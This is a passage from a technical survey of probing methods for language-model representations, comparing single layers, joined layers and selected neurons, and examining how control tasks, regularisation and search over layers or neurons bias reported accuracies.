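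The next table gives hypervolumes for multilayer probes, with shuffled-label training accuracy as the measure of complexity. In dependency parsing, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on.

| Language | Tags: fastText | Tags: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
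| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT and fixed word vectors perform similarly on part-of-speech tagging in most languages. When the nuclear norm is used to measure probe complexity, fixed word vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag scores 72% to 87%, which leaves little room for context to help. BERT leads on parsing in four of the five languages, often by a wide margin. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need harder probing tasks.

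Their finding that a one-hot representation was the best input for very simple linear probes deserves less weight. This representation gives each word type its own vector, and those vectors are trained together with the probe. The rank and nuclear norm cover only the final weight matrix, so the measured complexity leaves out most of what this probe learns.

Comparing input sizes depends heavily on the choice of complexity measure. The number of tags limits the rank at every input size, so rank hardly reflects the extra inputs. The nuclear norm can even fall when the input grows. If an experimenter joins 13 identical copies of a layer and divides the original weights equally among them, the nuclear norm shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, so the larger probe looks simpler even though its predictions are the same.

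Training accuracy on shuffled labels has neither problem, but it is uninformative if the dataset is small enough for every probe to fit all the shuffled labels.

With a large enough dataset, an experimenter could draw separate accuracy-complexity frontiers for the best neuron, one layer and all layers joined. If joining layers helps only by giving the probe more capacity, a multilayer probe on one layer should be about as accurate as a probe on the joined layers that fits shuffled labels equally well, and the frontiers for one layer and all layers should roughly coincide. If the joined layers allow higher accuracy at the same complexity, extra capacity of this kind doesn't explain their lead.

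## What joining layers adds to a probe's score

Durrani and colleagues trained linear probes on the concatenated layers of each of four language models, trained new probes on a small set of chosen neurons, and ran control tasks with both the full and the reduced inputs. The models were BERT, ELMo (3 layers of 1,024 neurons), a transformer version of ELMo (7 layers of 1,024) and XLNet, which has as many layers and neurons as BERT but a different training objective.

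They probed for parts of speech and three other properties of words. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, for example as a location or an event. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word one of 1,272 categories that describe its role in the sentence's structure.

Durrani and colleagues choose neurons by their weights in the probe on all layers. For each tag, they take the neurons with the largest absolute weights, adding more until the set reaches a given size. They then train a new probe on that set alone. If its accuracy is more than half a point below the full probe's, they enlarge the set by 1% of the network's neurons and try again.

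The table gives the paper's results for BERT. The paper reports accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the accuracy on the control task.

| Task | Neurons | Accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 9,984 | 96.04 | 14.45 | 81.59 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 95.86 | 31.68 | 64.18 |
| Semantic tags | 9,984 | 92.09 | 5.77 | 86.32 |
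| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.12 | 27.17 | 64.95 |
| Chunking | 9,984 | 95.01 | 16.30 | 78.71 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 94.99 | 29.19 | 65.80 |
| CCG supertags | 9,984 | 92.16 | 7.33 | 84.83 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 92.36 | 15.06 | 77.30 |

On part-of-speech tagging, removing 96% of the neurons lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.18 points on the real tags and 17.41 points on the random ones. Durrani and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy of a probe on all the neurons may come from memorising, and that the smaller set's higher selectivity supports their method of choosing neurons.

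### Smaller or better chosen

Part of this result follows from the stopping rule. Durrani and colleagues accept a set only when its real accuracy is within half a point of the full probe's, so real accuracy can hardly fall, but the rule doesn't limit how far control accuracy can fall. If a smaller input makes random tags harder to learn, any method that shrinks the input under this rule will raise selectivity.

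The random tags may also have been harder to learn because of how the neurons were selected, not only because there were fewer of them. The 400 neurons kept from the 9,984 were the most useful to a probe for predicting the real tags. Neurons that help tell individual words apart without indicating their part of speech would get small weights and be dropped, so the control probe has to work with neurons picked for a different task. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe did not have this handicap, because training could choose ten new directions for the random tags.

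Retraining on random sets of 400 neurons would separate the effect of using fewer neurons from the effect of how they were selected. If such sets reached 75% on the control task, the smaller size would account for 6.6 points of the 17.4-point fall and the selection for the other 10.8. A further test would rank the neurons by their weights in a probe trained on the random tags, then train the control probe on the top 400. If that probe scored far above 64%, the selectivity of 31.68 would mostly reflect which task was used to select the neurons.

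Durrani and colleagues report neither experiment, so their figures don't show how much memorising comes from input size. Within BERT, control accuracy falls least for CCG supertags, the task for which they kept the most neurons, as expected if input size mattered. This is weak evidence, because the tasks also have different tags.

Comparing the four models gives no support for a simple effect of size. These are the results for parts of speech:

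| Model | All neurons | Selectivity | Control accuracy | Neurons kept | Selectivity | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 3,072 | 19.82 | 76.66 | 368 | 38.51 | 57.71 |
| Transformer ELMo | 7,168 | 22.65 | 73.74 | 430 | 37.31 | 58.76 |
| BERT | 9,984 | 14.45 | 81.59 | 400 | 31.68 | 64.18 |
| XLNet | 9,984 | 23.49 | 72.64 | 400 | 31.82 | 64.67 |

Probes are 9 points more accurate on random tags with BERT than with XLNet, even though the two networks have the same number of neurons and their probes used the same penalties for this task. ELMo has less than a third as many neurons as XLNet but also has a higher control accuracy. Its probe had an L2 penalty a hundred times weaker, which may explain some of the difference. The networks also differ in how easily a probe can recognise a word from their activations, as the untrained baselines showed.

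The penalties deserve some suspicion in any case. Durrani and colleagues chose them with the score

$$S = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l),$$

where $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies when the probe keeps only the top or bottom fifth of its neurons, $A_z$ is the accuracy of an unpenalised probe and $A_l$ that of the penalised one. Half of the score rewards a clear ranking of the neurons. That suits their purpose, but it means that they did not tune the full probe to generalise as well as it could, and full probes are one side of the comparison.

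### Zeroing neurons without retraining

Durrani and colleagues obtain $A_t$ and $A_b$ by setting the other neurons to zero in the test data, without changing the probe's weights. For parts of speech in BERT, the top fifth of neurons (about 2,000) scores 90.16%, a random fifth 28.45% and the bottom fifth 16.86%.

Scores taken without retraining the probe don't measure what the neurons contain. The top 2,000 neurons score 90.16% without retraining, while the top 400 score 95.86% with it. The gap is wider in ELMo, where 614 neurons score 83.01% without retraining and 368 score 96.22% with it. The larger set should contain nearly everything that the smaller one does. It scores lower because the probe learned its weights with all the neurons present, so removing most of them upsets the balance between the tags' scores.

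A random fifth of the neurons therefore scores low because the L1 penalty encouraged this particular probe to put most of its weight on other neurons. Those 2,000 random neurons may still hold more than a little information about parts of speech.

Comparisons between tasks need the same caution. On CCG supertags, a random fifth of BERT's neurons scores 71.11%, close to the 75.13% of the top fifth. Durrani and colleagues infer that information for complex tasks is spread more widely. But they used an L1 penalty a hundred times weaker for CCG supertags than for parts of speech, and a weaker penalty lets a probe spread its weights over more neurons. The penalty can't fully explain the result, though. Semantic tagging had the same penalties as part-of-speech tagging and also needed only 400 neurons, but a random fifth scores 64.28% on it.

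The retrained sets are better evidence, although their sizes depend on how much accuracy the probe may lose. On CCG supertags, a probe on Transformer ELMo needs 2,365 neurons, a third of the network, to lose no more than half a point. When Durrani and colleagues allow a loss of two points, 716 neurons are enough.

### When one layer matches all of them

The retrained set of 400 neurons is about half the size of one BERT layer, but it includes neurons from every layer. The results so far therefore don't show whether a single layer would have scored as well as all 13 together.

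Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for BERT and XLNet in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They trained a linear probe on each layer and one on all the layers joined, and called a layer redundant for a task if its probe reached 99% of the joined probe's performance. On the same four word-level tasks, up to 11 layers of BERT and up to 10 of XLNet were redundant. On seven tasks about whole sentences or pairs of sentences, far fewer layers were redundant, and none of them were lower layers. No BERT layer was redundant for RTE, the task of judging whether one text follows from another.

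If a layer passes, the other 12 add at most about 1% to the score, at least for these probes. So joining layers seems to add little beyond a well-chosen single layer for word-level tasks. Dalvi and colleagues caution that redundant layers may still differ, including in how they represent the knowledge.

The 99% rule is stricter when the joined probe's score is lower. If the joined probe gets 96% right, a layer can pass with 95.04%, which means 24% more errors. If the joined probe gets 70% right, a layer needs 69.3% and can make only about 2% more errors. This difference alone could explain some of the contrast between tagging and harder tasks. Dalvi and colleagues report results on RTE's development set, which has only 277 examples, so two or three answers could make a layer miss the threshold.

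The rule also uses the joined probe's accuracy as the measure of what the network encodes. If the joined probe overfits, the threshold drops and layers look redundant when they aren't. If it gains accuracy by memorising words, the threshold rises, and a layer that holds everything the network computed about grammar might not reach it. Dalvi and colleagues used the same penalties (both set to $10^{-5}$) for 768 inputs and for 9,984, and no control task shows which error is larger.

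Low layers also fail on the sentence-level tasks because the probe reads only the vector of one special token from the network fine-tuned on the task. That token is the same in every input, so its vector in BERT's embedding layer contains nothing about the sentence. The vector picks up information from the other tokens only layer by layer. A probe that read the whole sentence at a low layer might do much better.

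#### Removing neurons without looking at the labels

Another experiment by Dalvi and colleagues avoids the selection problem in the 400-neuron result. They grouped neurons from all layers by the correlation of their activations, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained probes on these. The grouping used no task labels. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss in average accuracy.

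That leaves about 1,500 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, or roughly two layers' worth. The discarded neurons were not necessarily copies of the kept ones, because at this setting the groups could include neurons with correlations as low as about 0.3. With a much stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. A joined vector therefore contains a good deal of repeated information, and a penalised probe gains less from it over a single layer than the count of 9,984 inputs suggests.

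### Where a joined probe puts its weight

Durrani and colleagues also count how many of the top neurons are in each layer. In XLNet and transformer ELMo, the top neurons for parts of speech are mainly in the lower layers, and those for CCG supertags are mainly in the last layers. In BERT, the top neurons for both come from every layer.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When they probed each layer separately, probes on the middle layers usually did best. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they selected layer 11 of 32.

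They also trained a probe on all the layers joined, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only 0.01% to 0.5% of the weights nonzero. The surviving neurons came from many layers. The last layer supplied the most, although a probe could read grammaticality better from a different layer.

One possible explanation is that an L1 penalty discourages a probe from selecting several neurons with the same signal. If the middle layers resemble one another, a few neurons can represent all of them, while a layer that differs from its neighbours can contribute more. Dalvi and colleagues did find that the last two layers of the models they studied are much less similar to each other than other adjacent pairs are. If this explanation is right, the number of neurons selected from a layer would reflect how distinctive the layer is as well as how much information it holds.

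Wang and colleagues use the joined probe only to select neurons. They then refit a probe on those neurons and compare it with probes on random sets of the same size. This comparison is missing for the 400 neurons in BERT, as the next section discusses.

### Regularisation strength

Bakker and Louizos compared one layer with all layers on six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model reads a multiple-choice question, and a linear probe predicts the correct option from the activations just before the model answers. The single layer is the one 80% of the way through the network. Scores are AUROC in percent, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A smaller $C$ means a stronger L2 penalty.

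| Dataset | One layer, $C=1$ | All layers, $C=1$ | All layers, $C=0.1$ | All layers, $C=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| MMLU, two options | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| SciQ, two options | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| MMLU, four options | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| SciQ, four options | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

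With equal $C$, the joined probe scores lower on four datasets, the same on one and higher on one, and averages 0.3 points lower. With $C=0.01$, it scores higher on all six and averages 0.3 points higher. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and Bakker and Louizos claim only that the two kinds of probe perform similarly. But the choice of penalty can change which one scores higher on average.

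Neither column is a fair match for the single layer. Picking the best of three penalties for the joined probe would give it two more tries. Using the same $C$ for both looks even-handed, but it restrains the joined probe less. As with the nuclear norm, a probe can shrink its penalty by dividing its weights among copies of a layer. If the weights on one of $k$ identical layers are $v$, weights of $v/k$ on every layer give the same predictions, and the sum of their squares is

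$$k\left\lVert \frac{v}{k}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{k}.$$

When $k$ identical layers are joined, a probe can split a weight $v$ evenly across the $k$ copies and make the same predictions with an L2 penalty $k$ times smaller. With 32 layers, a joined probe at $C=1$ therefore behaves like a single-layer probe at $C=32$, and matching a single-layer probe at $C=1$ would take $C=1/32$, or about 0.03. Real layers aren't identical, but Bakker and Louizos rescale every neuron to the same variance, so joining 32 layers of equal width still multiplies the total variance by 32. An L1 penalty doesn't shrink in this way, because $k$ weights of size $v/k$ add up to $v$.

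By this reasoning, the fairest columns for the joined probe lie between $C=0.1$ and $C=0.01$, where it leads by 0.1 to 0.3 points on average. A better experiment would use validation data to select a penalty for each input size from the same wide range. The single layer might also have scored higher with a penalty other than $C=1$.

#### A multilayer probe that does worse on all layers

In another experiment, Bakker and Louizos predict whether a separate safety model will label a response unsafe. They train on 600 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat.

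| Probe | Dataset | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | BeaverTails | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Linear | Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Multilayer, 64 hidden units | BeaverTails | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Multilayer, 64 hidden units | Toxic-chat | 83.5 | 72.9 |

Joining the layers hardly affects the linear probe's score but lowers the multilayer probe's by 8 to 11 points. Since the joined input contains the single layer, the drop must come from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, joining the layers raises the number of weights into the hidden units from about 262,000 to 8.4 million. The training data hardly constrain so many weights, particularly because unsafe responses are rare. On BeaverTails, they make up 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, or about 12 of the 600.

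Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, but say they did not test this. Their result is weak evidence that the layers interfere with one another.

### One layer and all layers at the same input dimension

Bakker and Louizos designed their main method to move probes between models, but it also keeps the input dimension fixed. They pick 300 training examples as anchors and describe every new example by the 300 angles between its activation vector and the anchors' vectors. The probe receives 300 numbers whether they compute the angles from one layer or from all layers joined.

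The probes predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, based on the first part of the solution. They had 2,000 training examples, and the scores are averages over four models.

| Probe's input | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens | After 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, all neurons | 78.0 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| One layer, 300 angles | 81.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| All layers, 300 angles | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.9 |

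With the input dimension held at 300, joining the layers adds at most 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the neurons of one layer with 300 angles adds 3 to 4 points. The smaller input may have reduced overfitting, because a linear probe on 4,096 neurons can fit any labelling of 2,000 examples in general position, while a probe on 300 numbers can't. Angles are nonlinear functions of the activations, which could also have helped.

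If Bakker and Louizos had reported only the top and bottom rows, a reader might have credited the whole gain to joining the layers. They do compare only those two inputs when they test the same probes on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems, where the angles from all layers score 75.3 and the neurons of one layer score 63.0. The result can help someone choose a monitor, but it can't show how much of the 12-point lead comes from joining the layers.

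Bakker and Louizos join the raw activations without rescaling each layer, so layers with large activations dominate the angles. If a few layers have much larger activations than the others, the angles from "all layers" may in effect describe only those few.

### Which single layer to compare with

Unlike a joined probe, a single-layer probe requires choosing a layer, and that choice can matter more than joining layers does. The most lenient comparison for the joined probe is with the average single layer. Bakker and Louizos make this comparison when testing whether probes that tell unsafe prompts from similar safe ones still work after the model is updated. Before any update, angles computed from six joined layers of Qwen2.5-3B score 99.3, while angles from each of the six layers alone score 93.8 on average. The joined and single-layer inputs both have 315 numbers, so size can't explain the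 difference. But a single good layer might reach 99 by itself, with weak layers pulling the average down.

Comparing the joined probe with a single layer fixed in advance is a harder test for the joined probe, as long as that layer is a good one. Bakker and Louizos find in their multiple-choice experiment that joining helps mainly in comparison with shallow layers. Wang and colleagues instead choose the best layer for each model on held-out sentences they had corrupted, and report results on separate collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the choice of layer can't fit chance patterns in the test data.

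Choosing the layer by its test score favours the single layer over joined layers. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this openly in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They train linear probes on models that act for a user through tools such as email, to detect whether the latest tool result contains instructions hidden by an attacker. The test uses tasks, attacks and system prompts that are all absent from training. The best layer's AUROC is between 0.934 and 0.979 in eight models, but which layer is best differs between models. For example, it is layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2.

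Dong and colleagues select these layers by their scores on the test itself, to describe the strongest signal in each model. In practice, they recommend selecting layers on a separate calibration set. Their claim that the signal exists doesn't depend on the exact maximum, but a comparison with a joined probe would, because the single-layer score would be the best of dozens of attempts and the joined score would come from one.

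#### Searching over combinations of layers

The advantage reverses when an experimenter searches over combinations of layers for the highest accuracy. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three. If the search also includes single layers, the winner cannot score below the best of them, so reporting that a combination "matches or beats" every layer adds no information.

The larger search will tend to find a higher score even when the combinations are no better than single layers. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 1,000 examples. Chance then moves each measured accuracy by about 0.95 points. The table gives the expected score of the highest-scoring probe, first with independent chance errors across probes and then with a correlation of 0.9 between them.

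| Search | Candidates | Winner, independent errors | Winner, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 32 | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| Sets of three layers | 4,960 | 93.5% | 91.1% |

The correlated case is more realistic, since all the probes are tested on the same examples and many of the sets share layers. The best set of three still leads by half a point, which is more than joining all the layers gained on most of the datasets above. Searching over penalties, random seeds or training lengths has the same effect if one side of the comparison gets a larger search.

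Testing the winners on fresh data removes this bonus. The experimenter would choose the best single layer and the best combination on validation data, each with its own penalty, and then score only those two on a test set not used in the search. A large search can still pick a combination that fits the validation data by chance, but this would lower the combination's test score rather than raise it.

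## Single neurons and small sets of neurons

A linear probe on one neuron has hardly any room to memorise, because for a yes-or-no property it has only one weight and one bias. But researchers rarely fix the neuron in advance. They usually score hundreds or thousands of neurons and report the best, and this search restores some of the freedom to overfit. When they compare a layer with its best neuron, the probe's extra weights can therefore inflate the layer's score, while the search can bias the comparison the other way by inflating the neuron's score.

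### The best of 9,984 useless neurons

Suppose that none of BERT-base's 9,984 neurons carries any information about a yes-or-no property, and that the neurons are independent of one another. An experimenter fits a one-neuron probe to each of them on training data, then scores all the probes on 100 validation examples, half of them positive. Each probe is in effect tossing coins, so its number of correct answers averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A given neuron has a probability of only 0.000092 of getting 69 or more right. The probability that at least one of them does is

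$$1-(1-0.000092)^{9984} \approx 0.60,$$

and the best neuron's expected accuracy is 69%.

| Validation examples | Best of 768 useless neurons | Best of 9,984 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 52% |

The number of validation examples affects the bonus much more than the number of neurons does. Real neurons are correlated, which makes the bonus somewhat smaller. Choosing each neuron's threshold on the same validation examples would make it larger.

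As with searches over layers, a fresh test set removes the inflation in accuracy that comes from picking the best neuron. On 100 new examples, the selected neuron's expected accuracy is 50% again, though its measured accuracy will fall anywhere between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

Testing on fresh data doesn't correct a poor selection, though. If one of the neurons had a true accuracy of 65%, it would reach 69% on fewer than a quarter of validation sets of this size. The experimenter would often select a useless neuron instead, measure chance accuracy on the test set, and perhaps wrongly conclude that no neuron carries the property. With 1,000 validation examples, the experimenter would almost always select the informative neuron.

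Searching over sets of neurons is harder still. A layer of 768 neurons contains 294,528 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten, which is too many to try, so researchers use shortcuts.

### Three ways to choose neurons

#### Ranking by weight

The method that needs the least compute trains one linear probe on the whole layer and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) averages each neuron's absolute weights over all the labels, sorts the neurons by this average, and then trains a new probe on the top $k$.

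An earlier version of the ranking gave every label an equal share of the places. Antverg and Belinkov explain that they changed this because it could rank useless neurons above useful ones. If ten neurons matter for label A and only two for label B, each label still gets five of the first ten places, so three useless neurons chosen for B rank above five useful ones for A.

The main weakness of ranking neurons by weight is that a weight describes a neuron's role in one probe. If ten neurons are copies of one another, an L2 penalty divides the weight among them, and each can rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies. For a similar reason, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspect in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that choosing neurons by how well they predict is more robust.

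#### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

A greedy search first finds the neuron that predicts best alone, then the neuron that most improves prediction when added to the first, and so on. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 neurons out of 768 this way means training about 37,000 probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe they train only once.

For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, they estimate the mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$ of the activation vectors. They treat these vectors as draws from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. For any set of neurons $C$, Bayes' rule then gives

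$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}.$$

To get the probe for a smaller set, they just delete the other neurons' entries from the means and covariances. They fit the distributions on training data, choose neurons by how well they predict on validation data, and test the chosen neurons on separate data, so the search can't inflate the final score.

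Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, about 35 neurons were enough on average, and adding more helped little. Fixed fastText vectors needed only about 10. With two neurons, the share of the label's entropy that the probe explained was about 0.31 for fastText, roughly twice as much as for BERT. With 50 neurons, the difference was only 0.05. The search had more neurons to choose from in BERT, which should have helped BERT if anything.

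Their estimates of information sometimes fell as they added neurons, although the true information can't fall. A linear probe can ignore an extra neuron by giving it zero weight, but a Gaussian probe has to model every neuron it receives, so a useless neuron can lower its estimate if the model is wrong.

Suppose a neuron has the same distribution under both labels, with rare extreme values. By chance, more of the extreme values in the training data belong to label A, so the probe estimates a standard deviation of 3 for A and 1 for B, both with a mean of 0. It will then treat activations near zero as about three times as likely under B as under A. The risk of overfitting also grows with the number of neurons. For $k$ neurons, the probe estimates $k$ means and $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances per label, which is 65 numbers for 10 neurons and 1,325 for 50.

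Torroba Hennigen and colleagues handle the decline by reporting the best estimate from any subset of the chosen neurons. If the experimenter uses the test data to find that subset, however, picking the best of many results again slightly inflates the estimate.

#### Sparse probing

The third method, from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), uses a linear probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights. They ran it on over 100 yes-or-no features of text in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their neurons are the hidden units inside each layer. For each feature and layer, they first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples. They then chose $k$ of these by one of several rules, trained a new logistic regression on them and scored it on held-out data.

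The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over models and features, for the best layer in each case. The "exact search" looks for the set of $k$ neurons with the provably lowest training loss, but it often reached its one-minute time limit.

| How they chose the neurons | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.3 | 62.9 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Difference in mean activation | 83.2 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
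| Weights of an L1 probe | 81.8 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 90.6 |
| Exact search | 83.1 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 90.2 |

Comparing averages works about as well as the exact search. The weight ranking is the worst of the three rules for one neuron and the best for eight. Random neurons gain fastest, and their gap to the best rule shrinks from 26 points to 15. Their 57.3% is hard to judge because F1 has no fixed chance level. Always answering "yes" scores 33% when a fifth of the examples are positive and 67% when half are. If the random neurons also came from the shortlist of 1,024, they were already better than average.

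Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorise. That is true of the probe itself, and most of their datasets have thousands of examples, so the search for neurons can't have added much either. A bigger concern is that a high score doesn't show that a neuron responds only to the feature being probed. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 95%, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in running text. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to lower the score. In the early layers, neurons that almost perfectly picked out a compound such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases.

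### A good ranking or a good probe

Researchers often use a probe to rank neurons, then judge the ranking by training the same kind of probe on the top $k$ neurons. Antverg and Belinkov point out that a high score can then come from either the ranking or the probe. To separate the two effects, they paired each of two probes, one linear and one Gaussian, with each of seven rankings. Three rankings came from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe's greedy search and the differences between the labels' mean activations. Three more reversed these, putting the supposedly worst neurons first, and the last was random. They ran all 14 combinations, with up to 150 neurons, on 156 configurations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

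In almost half of the configurations, the results looked as one would hope. Every ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one. The other configurations followed two stranger patterns:

- In some, the Gaussian probe with random or even reversed neurons eventually beat the linear probe with its own best neurons.
- In others, the Gaussian probe failed after a few neurons, sometimes falling below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe then did better with random or reversed neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its own favourites.

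An experimenter who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have misjudged the rankings in both cases. But with the probe held fixed, each ranking generally did better than its reverse, and random neurons fell in between, so the rankings do carry information.

The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one with six of the seven rankings at 10 neurons, and with five of them at 50 and 150. But beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear probe in every configuration and with every ranking. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian probe tends to memorise which label goes with each word. This explanation fits the fact that most part-of-speech configurations belong to the first strange pattern, since pronouns, determiners and other closed classes contain few words and are easy to memorise. Two probes with the same 50 inputs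 can therefore differ in capacity, so matching the input dimension is only fair if the type of probe is also the same.

For small sets of neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but for larger sets its own ranking was better. Greedy selection tests every neuron individually but only a tiny share of the possible sets of two or more, and it tends to miss informative neurons whose activations are not normally distributed.

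Overlap between rankings is another way to check whether a selection reflects more than chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 768 share 13 on average. When Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in layer 7 by mean difference, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. Noise in two separate datasets is unlikely to produce that much overlap.

### Size-matched sets

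The fairest way to test a selected set of neurons is to compare it with random sets of the same size, so that input dimension is equal, using the same type of probe and the same tuning. This comparison is missing for the 400 BERT neurons selected by Durrani and colleagues, so most sets of 400 might do nearly as well.

#### Random neurons in image networks

Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough random set of neurons does about as well as the same number of top principal components. In their ResNet50, this took about 20% of the layer, or about 400 neurons, and smaller random sets did worse than the components. A set of neurons chosen using the labels could still do better than both, since neither random selection nor PCA uses the labels.

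Random neurons also clearly beat the same number of random projections, each of which is a random mixture of all 2,048 neurons. The number of inputs therefore can't explain the difference, and the individual neurons must be a better set of axes for these tasks than random ones. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for compound words in Pythia-1B, where the best 50 neurons in an early layer outperformed the best 50 random mixtures, chosen from as many mixtures as the layer has neurons.

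Random sets of neurons perform well only when the layer is wide. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with only eight neurons in that layer, probes needed about 90% of them, or seven to eight neurons. As they removed neurons, accuracy dropped mainly on a few classes, so a random set that nearly matches the full layer's average accuracy may still lack information needed to identify those classes.

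#### Selected and random neurons for detecting hallucinations

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, made the comparison for language models. Their probes predict whether a model will hallucinate, that is, give a fluent but false answer, before it starts to answer a factual question. They tested Mistral, Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each hidden unit in every layer a score based on its activation, then ranked the units by how much this score differed on average between true and false answers, weighted by how strongly the unit affects its layer's output.

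They chose the neurons on one dataset, then trained and tested probes on two others, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, so the choice couldn't depend on chance patterns in the test labels. For selected sets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer. Without this matching, the selected neurons could outperform random ones just because they came from better layers.

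On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three models at every set size, though the lead shrank as the sets grew. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's selected neurons were ahead in sets of up to 64 neurons, Llama's were slightly ahead in sets of up to 128, and Qwen's were never ahead. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so small differences there are uncertain.

With 250 random sets, one can also count how many match or beat the selected set, as with the reinitialised networks earlier. If none does, the p-value is $1/251$, or about 0.004. This is a better test than comparing the selected set with the average, because roughly half of the random sets beat the average too.

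The lead reversed at much larger input sizes. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared inputs with as many dimensions as the model's residual stream, several thousand, on the dataset they used for selection. The scores are cross-validated AUROC, with neurons chosen only on the training part of each split.

| Input | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
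| Random neurons from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets show that the selection had not found the neurons that matter. Without them, a reader might have concluded that it had, because the selected neurons and the residual stream were matched in size. Comparing the selected neurons with the lowest-ranked ones would be even more misleading because, unlike typical neurons, the lowest-ranked ones are close to useless. The selected neurons probably did worse than the random sets because the ranking scores each neuron alone. Many of the top-ranked neurons can therefore carry the same signal, mostly from the upper layers, while a random set is more varied.

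On TriviaQA, a linear probe on just 16 selected neurons scored higher than a linear probe on the last layer's whole residual stream. But the linear probe on the residual stream missed much of the information there. It reached only 0.72 to 0.76, while a multilayer probe on the same residual stream reached 0.82 to 0.84. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean that the residual stream had less information than the 16 neurons.

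*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models answering medical questions. Its probes detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, and the paper describes the signal as distributed and redundant.

### One neuron and one direction

Papers sometimes report that a property lies along "a single direction", which is easy to confuse with a single neuron. A probe on a single neuron takes one activation as input, whereas a probe along a direction thresholds a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. The direction probe's input dimension is therefore the width of the layer, and training has to fit a weight for every neuron.

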